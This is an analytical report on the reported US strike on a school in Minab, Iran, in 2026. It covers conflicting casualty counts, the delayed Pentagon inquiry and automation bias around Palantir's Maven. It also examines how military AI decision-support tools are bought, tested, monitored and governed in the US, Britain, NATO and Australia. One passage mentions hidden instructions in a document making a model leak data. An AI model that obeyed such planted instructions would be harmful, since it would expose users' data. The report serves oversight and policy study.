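28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Amnesty International UK, citing US officials, says American and Israeli attacks began across the country at 9.45 a.m. When news of the bombing reached the school, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10.15. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, when many children were still waiting. One father had driven away with his ten-year-old son ten minutes before he heard the explosions, a Minab resident told the Associated Press.

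Hindustan Times reports that officials told Bloomberg two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three missiles across the whole compound. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not verify how many weapons hit the school.

Counts of the dead also differ. Cohen reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, while the Associated Press reports that state media put the total at 168. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites a final count of 156 from Minab's prosecutor in early April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. US senators cited a reported figure of at least 175 in a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

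Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has probably made the most careful count. After months of checking open sources, it identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and it puts the total at between 157 and 168. That range is close to the prosecutor's figure, although Airwars could not visit the site and the Iranian government has used the deaths in its propaganda. Most reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but the prosecutor's list contains 73 boys and 47 girls.

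The pace of the campaign was highest on that first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 over the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. However, planners could also prepare longest for the first day, because the United States chose when to begin.

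### The inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. Trump blamed Iran a week later, saying its munitions were inaccurate. Cohen reports that by then the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, and that the results indicated an American strike.

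In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. He submitted his findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the DIA usually reviews all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike and said that Pentagon leaders feared another embarrassing DIA report. In 2025 a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official instead told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the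 third stage, and blamed the delay since April on failures that went back years and involved many layers.

Both explanations may be partly true. A long chain of errors takes time to reconstruct, but officials told Bloomberg in October that the work had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries Bloomberg's text, reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. In 2021, by contrast, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility for a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

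Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after completion, which would have little effect if the Pentagon kept describing the investigation as unfinished.

Hindustan Times reports that a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a separate strike at Lamerd. The finding is not binding. On 17 November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) began a legal analysis based on "the available evidence". The Pentagon's own report still seemed unpublished in early December 2026.

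### What part AI played

Early accounts mostly blamed people rather than AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other software but thought human error was the more likely cause. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare far more images and public records than analysts can. They also said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a known site that would probably have been on a target list for years.

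In September, according to Hindustan Times, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the investigation partly blamed some Central Command staff for relying too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System. They said these staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery, less time to finalise targets and cuts to civilian-protection staff.

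Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its reply is compatible with what the investigators reportedly found, because software can work as its maker intended while its users assume it does more.

That assumption is a form of automation bias, and it leads to errors of omission. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If a tool checks for this and flags 40 of them, ten of the remaining 960 records are out of date, or about 1 per cent. If the tool does not check, all 1,000 records are unflagged and 5 per cent are out of date. An analyst who wrongly believes that the tool checks will underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

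The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are not fully consistent. CNN's sources said that databases gave warnings and commanders bypassed them, while Bloomberg's said that staff were waiting for Maven to alert them. Perhaps the warnings in MIDB did not carry over into Maven, so people who worked mainly in Maven never saw them. Or the commanders may have seen the warnings and assumed that Maven had dealt with the problem. Public reporting does not settle which, so it is unclear whether the main fault lay in the link between the systems or in the decision to go ahead.

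After the strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. This description comes from one anonymous source, and there seem to be no published results on how many bad records the tools catch or how many false alarms they raise. The fact that Palantir built them suggests that Maven previously lacked such a check or had a much weaker one.

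None of this reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school as a target. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. The building's military label was also older than Claude. AI could still have affected when the base was hit, because Klare reports that senior officials said they used Maven to identify top-priority targets. If Maven moved the base up to the first day, it left less time to check the record, but no source reports that Maven did this.

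### Whether correcting one cause would have been enough

No published inquiry has answered this question, so the judgements here are inferences from incomplete and mostly anonymous reports.

An accurate record would almost certainly have prevented the cruise missile strike on the school, though the attack on the base next door might still have damaged the building. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the target list.

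Keeping records accurate has long been difficult, though. In 1999 the CIA supplied the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead, killing three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old. So a general order to keep records up to date would probably not have been enough without people to carry it out.

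Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would probably have prevented the strike if the 2019 note clearly identified a school. It would have been less likely to do so if the note recorded only physical changes. People reviewed the building more than once without correcting its entry, so another note in the database might have had no effect either.

More time alone might well have changed nothing. The record had been wrong for about ten years, and for most of that time there was no rush. Analysts with an extra week would probably have spent much of it on moving targets. But if a commander had obeyed the warnings and refused to approve the target until someone rechecked it, that would probably have saved the school, because recent imagery showed children in the yard.

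Such a rule need not have delayed the war much. If all 1,000 first-day targets had needed a half-hour check, the work would have taken 500 hours, or a ten-hour day for 50 people. The New York Times reports that the two main intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. Some checks would take much longer, and those analysts had other work, but the total still looks manageable because the United States could choose when to start the campaign.

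The staff cuts are harder to judge because it is unclear whether the job of Central Command's civilian-harm specialists included checking every target. Hegseth cut the team from ten people to one before the war, according to Harici. Working 50 hours a week each, ten people could have done those 500 hours of checks in one week, while one person would have needed ten weeks.

Hegseth also shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at Congress's direction in late 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that US forces must not strike. He said people in the Pentagon already knew when he worked there that the lists were out of date. The wrong entry for Minab had survived for years before the cuts, so restoring the staff might not have prevented the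 strike.

Correcting what staff expected of Maven would probably not have been enough either. Analysts who knew that it did not check for old intelligence would have had to check by hand, with the same deadline and shortage of people. Palantir's later tools might have done better had they existed in February and compared the record with recent images or public listings. Commanders had already bypassed one set of warnings for the sake of speed, but those concerned only the age of a record. A warning that showed children playing at the target would have been much harder to bypass.

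## Rules, testing and oversight

After the strike on the Minab school, Palantir built tools for catching faulty intelligence, but an armed force can demand such a check when it buys a system, tests it or approves its use. A different official can stop the system at each stage, but most of these officials examine only part of what can go wrong.

### Who can stop a system

When an army buys software that recommends targets, the official who signs the contract can refuse the purchase or insist on terms that are hard to add later, such as full logs, a right of audit and notice before the supplier changes the model. This safeguard depends largely on whether the official knows what to ask for. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the defence department, and its recommendations dealt with how agencies share lessons from such purchases.

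Before software can run on a military network, an authorising official must grant what the Pentagon calls an authorisation to operate. The team behind the software rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and picks security controls to match, such as encryption, log-ins and audit records. Assessors test those controls and list the remaining weaknesses. The official then accepts the risk, sets conditions or refuses. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new process with more automated and continuous checks, but it is still about cybersecurity.

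An authorisation is therefore a poor guide to whether answers are right. In this process "integrity" means that nobody has tampered with the data, so a stock return that a clerk typed wrongly can still have integrity. Assessors may check whether an attacker could poison a collection, but they do not normally check it for lapsed regulations or measure how often users accept bad advice. GenAI.mil's security accreditation, for example, does not indicate how often its models hallucinate. The NGC2 memo came out of this stage, after the contract award but before wide deployment.

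Operational testers are better placed to catch wrong answers and misplaced trust, because they watch ordinary soldiers use a system in realistic conditions. Each US service has its own testers, and a central office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the largest programmes and reports to Congress. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until it completes these tests. This requirement is a strong check on a new tank, but it cannot delay a chatbot bought by subscription, which has no production run.

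In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the central office from about 94 people to 46, arguing that much of its work duplicated what others did. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), so the office could hardly have examined them all even at its old size. With half the staff, it will have to leave more of them to testers who work for the service that wants the product. The department's policies on weapons testing also omit four leading practices, according to a GAO finding reported in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*.

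After testing, a commander decides whether to use the software in an operation and for what. She can stop using it within a minute, without a committee's approval. But she also needs its output more than anyone else, and she may never have seen the test results.

Someone should monitor how well the system works after deployment. According to KJZZ, for a review published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, including tools to identify targets and support tactical decisions. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the officials' uncertainty does not mean that there will be no monitoring. It is still worrying, because monitoring is much easier to build in at the start.

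An inquiry after an accident comes too late for the victims and can only prevent future accidents. It also depends on the organisation it investigates. The Pentagon, for example, controls both the Minab investigation and its publication date.

### Whether the weapons rules cover recommendations

The strictest American review of military AI applies to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

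The directive does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". Even within a weapon system, software that only makes recommendations does not need the senior review. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over the choice of target, and it expressly allows such a weapon to find and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them and prioritise the ones selected.

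If software finds a missile launcher and ranks it first, and an officer clicks on it to have an aircraft strike it, the officer has selected the target under the directive. No senior official then has to review the weapon, whereas three would have to if the software could attack the launcher by itself. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define that phrase or set a minimum time for the judgement. An officer who clicks after 20 seconds therefore counts as having selected the target, just as one who spends half an hour on it does.

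Semi-autonomous weapons must still undergo realistic testing and a legal review. Their displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, and their data sources must be auditable. The services must certify that operators have had the right training and must retest the software after changes. Several of these duties would directly address the failures of knowledge systems, so it matters a great deal whether a tool counts as part of a weapon system.

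The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as, roughly, one or more weapons plus the related equipment, services and people needed to use them. GenAI.mil is clearly outside that definition, even if a staff officer uses it to summarise a target file. Maven is harder to classify. Its users can go from a detection to a strike order on the same screen, which is a fair argument for treating it as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon does not seem to have published its view.

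In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive applies only to the defence department, not the CIA, and wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers limited.

The text may already have changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than starting again. But a new definition of autonomy would make little difference to Maven or GenAI.mil unless the department also changed the exclusion for systems that are not weapons.

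### American orders, principles and statutes

The clearest current orders are to deploy AI quickly. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with suppliers to give users the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive requirements that are not in statute. The memo lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". An office that refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to the department's technology chief.

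The memo requires the department to measure deployment speed, how much people use each system and the system's effect on missions, and says that future funding will depend mainly on the last two. It does not require error rates or the share of wrong answers that users catch. A good measure of mission impact might reflect these indirectly, but usage could rise because people had stopped checking answers.

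Guidance on responsible AI is weaker. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the memo was "not a department instruction", though people who build AI tools understood it to be important. Four of the ten officials in her survey said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The division that helps teach them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three posts by February 2026. Directive 3000.09 does require AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles, so the requirement to follow them is firmer for an anti-aircraft missile than for a system that summarises intelligence.

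A set of stricter rules has disappeared. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national-security memorandum, NSM-25, and a framework that banned some uses of AI and required safeguards for others. Two of the bans dealt directly with knowledge systems. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and they could not issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequately warning readers.

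The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, replaced NSM-25, and the framework presumably lost its force as well. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memo gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. The memo does require agencies to test AI for security and reliability and to use systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that the memo also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, and a plan for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. How much the memo requires in practice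 depends largely on the governance policy.

*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the memo as a decisive shift from caution to speed, while *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a more cautious stance. The two papers seem to compare the memo with different earlier policies. It is looser than the Biden rules it replaced, but more controlling than the administration's early policy, which left AI companies fairly free to act as they chose.

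The binding provisions Congress has passed mostly concern reports and organisational structures. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement covers systems that only make recommendations. Both committee versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 called for AI governance frameworks and cross-functional teams to oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The enacted law kept a cross-functional team, with an assessment framework due in 2027. If the department follows its own 30-day rule for replacing models, it will have replaced them several times by then.

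The department has set strict rules for AI output in software development, through an instruction from its chief information officer that came into force in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that programmers must treat code written by AI as unverified input, and that a person must approve any AI change to a safety-critical function. Teams must record which models and versions they used. Suppliers must let the department audit the use of their services and promise not to train outside models on its prompts. There seem to be no similar public rules for an AI-written summary that goes into a target file.

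### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain has gone further in applying one set of rules to all defence AI. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers office tools and decision support as well as weapons. Each main defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones to senior officials or ministers. The publication binds the ministry's staff, but it is internal policy, so a minister can change it without a vote in Parliament.

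NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are political commitments. The alliance set up a review board to turn them into practical standards, but each country decides how to apply them to its own forces.

| | US Directive 3000.09 (weapon systems) | Britain's JSP 936 (all defence AI) | NATO's principles |
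|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Specified officials approve most autonomous weapons | A senior officer in each main organisation | Clear human responsibility, but no specified post |
| Risk assessment | Legal review and analysis of possible failures | Ethical risk assessment for each project | No set procedure |
| Records | Technology and data sources open to audit | Documentation throughout the system's life | Traceable methods and sources |
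| Training | Services certify operators | Staff must be competent for their role | No specific duty |
| Review after changes | New tests, and sometimes a new senior review | Reassessment throughout the system's life | Testing throughout the system's life |

The British rules look the most useful for a system that answers logistics officers' questions, because they apply whether or not the software is part of a weapon. There is little public evidence on how well they work. A team can complete a risk assessment without testing how users behave, and outsiders rarely see its results.

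Australia's policy on AI in government requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI, but it exempts the defence portfolio, which may follow parts of the policy voluntarily. Like Britain, Australia has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Some lawyers argue that targeting software is a means or method of warfare and therefore needs this review, but governments have not agreed on that. A finding that the software is lawful would not establish that it is accurate.

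### The case for faster deployment

Delaying better tools also harms people. The database behind the Minab strike was long overdue for replacement, and staff who plan without software often produce unusable options. An official who blocks a better tool out of caution leaves these failures in place, and nobody will hold an inquiry into the mistakes the tool would have prevented.

Using an old model also carries risks. Some weaknesses that researchers have measured are less common in newer models, so a year-long approval process may leave soldiers with software that is less accurate than what they have on their phones. If the official tool is slow, staff may use an unofficial one that the organisation can't log. An enemy that updates its software every month could gain an advantage while a new version awaits approval.

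Some reviews repeat another office's work. The January memo orders more reciprocity, meaning that one office accepts another's authorisation. If the Navy has properly examined a product, a second examination by the Army may add months and find very little. Field use also produces evidence that laboratory testing cannot, because soldiers ask questions that testers never thought of.

Hegseth similarly argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him describing barriers to testing and authorisation as "operational risks". Whether he is right depends heavily on what happens after deployment. Suppose staff give 100,000 answers a month and make 5,000 errors, and a new tool would probably cut the errors to 4,000. However, there is a probability p that the tool has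 a hidden fault and would instead raise errors to 7,000. Six months of testing would reveal whether it has the fault.

If the army deploys at once and the tool is good, it avoids 6,000 errors over the six months. If the tool is bad and good monitoring exposes it after one month, the army suffers 2,000 extra errors. Deploying at once then causes fewer errors on average if

2,000p < 6,000(1 − p),

which holds for any p below 75 per cent. Without monitoring, the fault lasts the full six months and causes 12,000 extra errors, so p must be below 33 per cent. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for an organisation that watches its systems closely, which makes the three "don't know" answers in GAO's survey more serious.

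The sum also gives every error the same weight. This is reasonable for questions about leave or stock, where someone can correct a mistake the next day, but not for strikes, where one error may kill more than a hundred people.

Thirty days is enough time for some useful tests. If testers check n answers and find no invented facts, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model invents facts in fewer than one answer in 1,000, they need about 3,000 answers with no invented facts. At five minutes per answer, five people could check them in a 50-hour week. Writing the questions and establishing the right answers takes longer, but an army could do that once and keep the set secret for the next model. An army therefore needs a permanent team of testers to keep to a fast schedule without skipping tests.

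### Proposals for stricter control

One proposal is to extend weapons-style review to decision support, because a wrong recommendation can lead to a death just as a wrong shot can, and the person acting on it may catch few of the errors. But three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot review hundreds of tools, let alone every agent that staff build on GenAI.mil. A narrower rule would cover only software whose output feeds into decisions to use force, and let a less senior board do most of the reviews. The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 is a precedent, though not a binding one. It calls for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence" military AI, including systems that are not weapons.

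Incident reporting would let one headquarters learn from another's near miss. Civil aviation in the United States has had such a system since 1976. Pilots report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which runs it, and receive some protection from penalties in return. A military version might require a report whenever software contributed to a strike on the wrong target, showed a record to the wrong person or gave a dangerous answer that a user caught in time.

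Officers object that reports could reveal a system's weaknesses to an enemy and ruin the careers of those who file them. A classified register would remove most of the security risk, and protection for honest mistakes would remove much of the risk to careers. The number of reports is a harder problem. If two million users had to report every wrong answer, there would be too many to read, so the threshold for reporting would have to depend on how much harm an error could cause.

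Testing people and software together is probably the most valuable proposal, because neither a security check nor a model's accuracy score measures how much people rely on the software. Suppose 20 officers each review 200 recommendations, of which 20 are deliberately wrong. This gives 400 chances to catch an error, enough to estimate the share caught to within about five percentage points. The margin is somewhat wider in practice, because judgements by the same officer are not independent. The test would take each officer a few days. Critics can fairly reply that officers are more careful when they know they are being tested, so the result probably overstates how many errors they would normally catch.

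Minimum review times would prevent checks that last only seconds. They would also limit how many recommendations a team could approve in a day, which is part of their purpose. But a mobile launcher may leave before the time is up. A sensible rule would set a longer minimum for fixed targets, which are rarely urgent, and let a commander shorten the review for an urgent threat if she records why. Software could easily enforce the rule by measuring how long a file was open, but it couldn't show whether a tired reviewer had read the file or just waited.

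Independent audits help because a system's buyers, users and suppliers all benefit when it looks successful. In October 2026 Maven had the support of a Pentagon body called the Super Intelligence Office, which described its job as putting tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale" (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026). An office with that mission should not be the only one that judges the results. Auditors would need clearances, access to logs and people who understand the models. Suppliers worry about trade secrets, and an audit of a model has limited value if the department replaces the model two months later. An audit of the whole process, including the records, the display and the users' behaviour, would stay useful for longer.

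The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that decision support systems should help people make decisions about the use of force, not replace their judgement, because the law of war places its duties on people. It wants forces to test systems for the setting in which they will use them, train users in their limits and biases, and slow down where this would protect civilians. Some commanders will reply that a slower campaign can prolong a war and kill more people, which may be true in some battles but is a weak reason to rush an attack on a target that has stood in the same place for ten years.

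United Nations proposals concentrate on weapons. The Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026 on weapons that work without human control. Such a treaty would not by itself cover software that recommends a target to a person. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views, but created no duty to test or report.

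### Suppliers and limits on use

A supplier and an armed force often share responsibility for an error, as the dispute over Maven's part in the Minab strike shows. A contract can prevent some confusion about who is responsible by stating who checks the age of records, who tests each new model and who must tell users what the software does not check, so that they do not have to guess.

American law gives military suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. The last condition gives suppliers a good reason to disclose their models' weaknesses. It is less clear how the rule would apply to an LLM, because nobody can specify its answers precisely in advance.

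The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about whether a supplier may limit what the armed forces do with its product. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term normally associated with foreign threats, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

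Government policy now opposes such limits. The January memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into new AI contracts within 180 days, a period that ended on 8 July. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows. It also calls for contract terms that prevent companies from disabling, degrading or modifying a military AI system without prior approval, according to *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026).

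The main argument against supplier limits is democratic, because voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected the company. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work during an operation. If five suppliers each set different conditions, a planner may not know which model she is allowed to use for a task, and a vague term such as "autonomous" could cause a dispute while the operation is under way.

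Supporters of limits reply that a company is free to decide what it sells, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The supplier may also know more about where its model fails. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a technical claim as well as a moral one. Aircraft makers similarly set maximum speeds, and pilots do not regard this as interference in military policy. Allowing "any lawful use" does not settle the matter, because a use can be lawful and still beyond what the software can do.

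The worry that a supplier could interfere in an operation is a good reason to forbid a remote off switch, but a much weaker reason to reject a limit that both sides agreed in writing before the army used the product. Limits based on tested performance are also easier to defend than limits based on a company's values, since the government can repeat the test. A supplier's terms can never be the public's main protection, because the company may change them under commercial pressure and a competitor may offer none. A government that refuses to let suppliers set limits therefore needs strong testers of its own, but the Pentagon has halved the staff of its central testing office.

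The ban on unapproved changes may also delay urgent security repairs. If a supplier finds that hidden instructions in a document can make its model leak data, the supplier should repair the fault within hours. An approval process that takes weeks would leave the fault unrepaired, while a blanket approval would let the supplier change the model's answers without a new test. The contract could allow emergency security repairs without prior approval and require a short set of repeat tests straight afterwards.

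### What legislators and auditors can see

Members of Congress learn about these systems mainly through reports they order, classified briefings and letters that a department might not answer. On 24 July 2026 Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, sent Hegseth seven questions about the Minab strike and asked for answers by 14 August. The two central questions are what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and how anyone reviews the target afterwards. He also asked why the school stayed on the list for years. The other four questions are about the Pentagon's own report, including its release date and who still had to approve it.

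None of the seven questions mentions AI. That was reasonable in July, because the reports about reliance on Maven appeared in September, but it also shows how much legislators depend on leaks to know what to ask. A senator who had known in July that staff might have expected Maven to flag old records could have asked who told them it would, and whether anyone had tested this.

GAO can see much more, but it examines what Congress asks it to. A Senate committee's report had called for a review of the Army's network modernisation. In its audit of NGC2, published in August 2026, GAO therefore examined whether the programme met users' changing needs and whether the Army had worked out the schedule and cost of extending it to the whole force. The memo about open access to data appeared while GAO was working on the audit, which began in January 2025, but neither question covered who may open which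 records, whether what soldiers see is accurate, or how much they rely on it. The audit therefore does not establish that NGC2 is sound overall, and GAO did not claim that it does.

The October review addressed these risks more directly. Six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations, but the survey results KJZZ reports are officials' accounts of their own projects, not tests of the software. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties of the office overseeing responsible AI and deal with the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

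Secrecy limits what oversight bodies can publish, but much less than departments sometimes suggest. Congress could ask the Pentagon for the age of the records behind approved targets, the median time reviewers spend on a recommendation, the share they reject, and the share of planted errors they catch in exercises. An enemy would learn little from most of these figures if the Pentagon reported them once a year for a whole command. If even the annual figures are too sensitive to publish, committee staff with security clearances could read them in private and check whether they improve after each new model is introduced.
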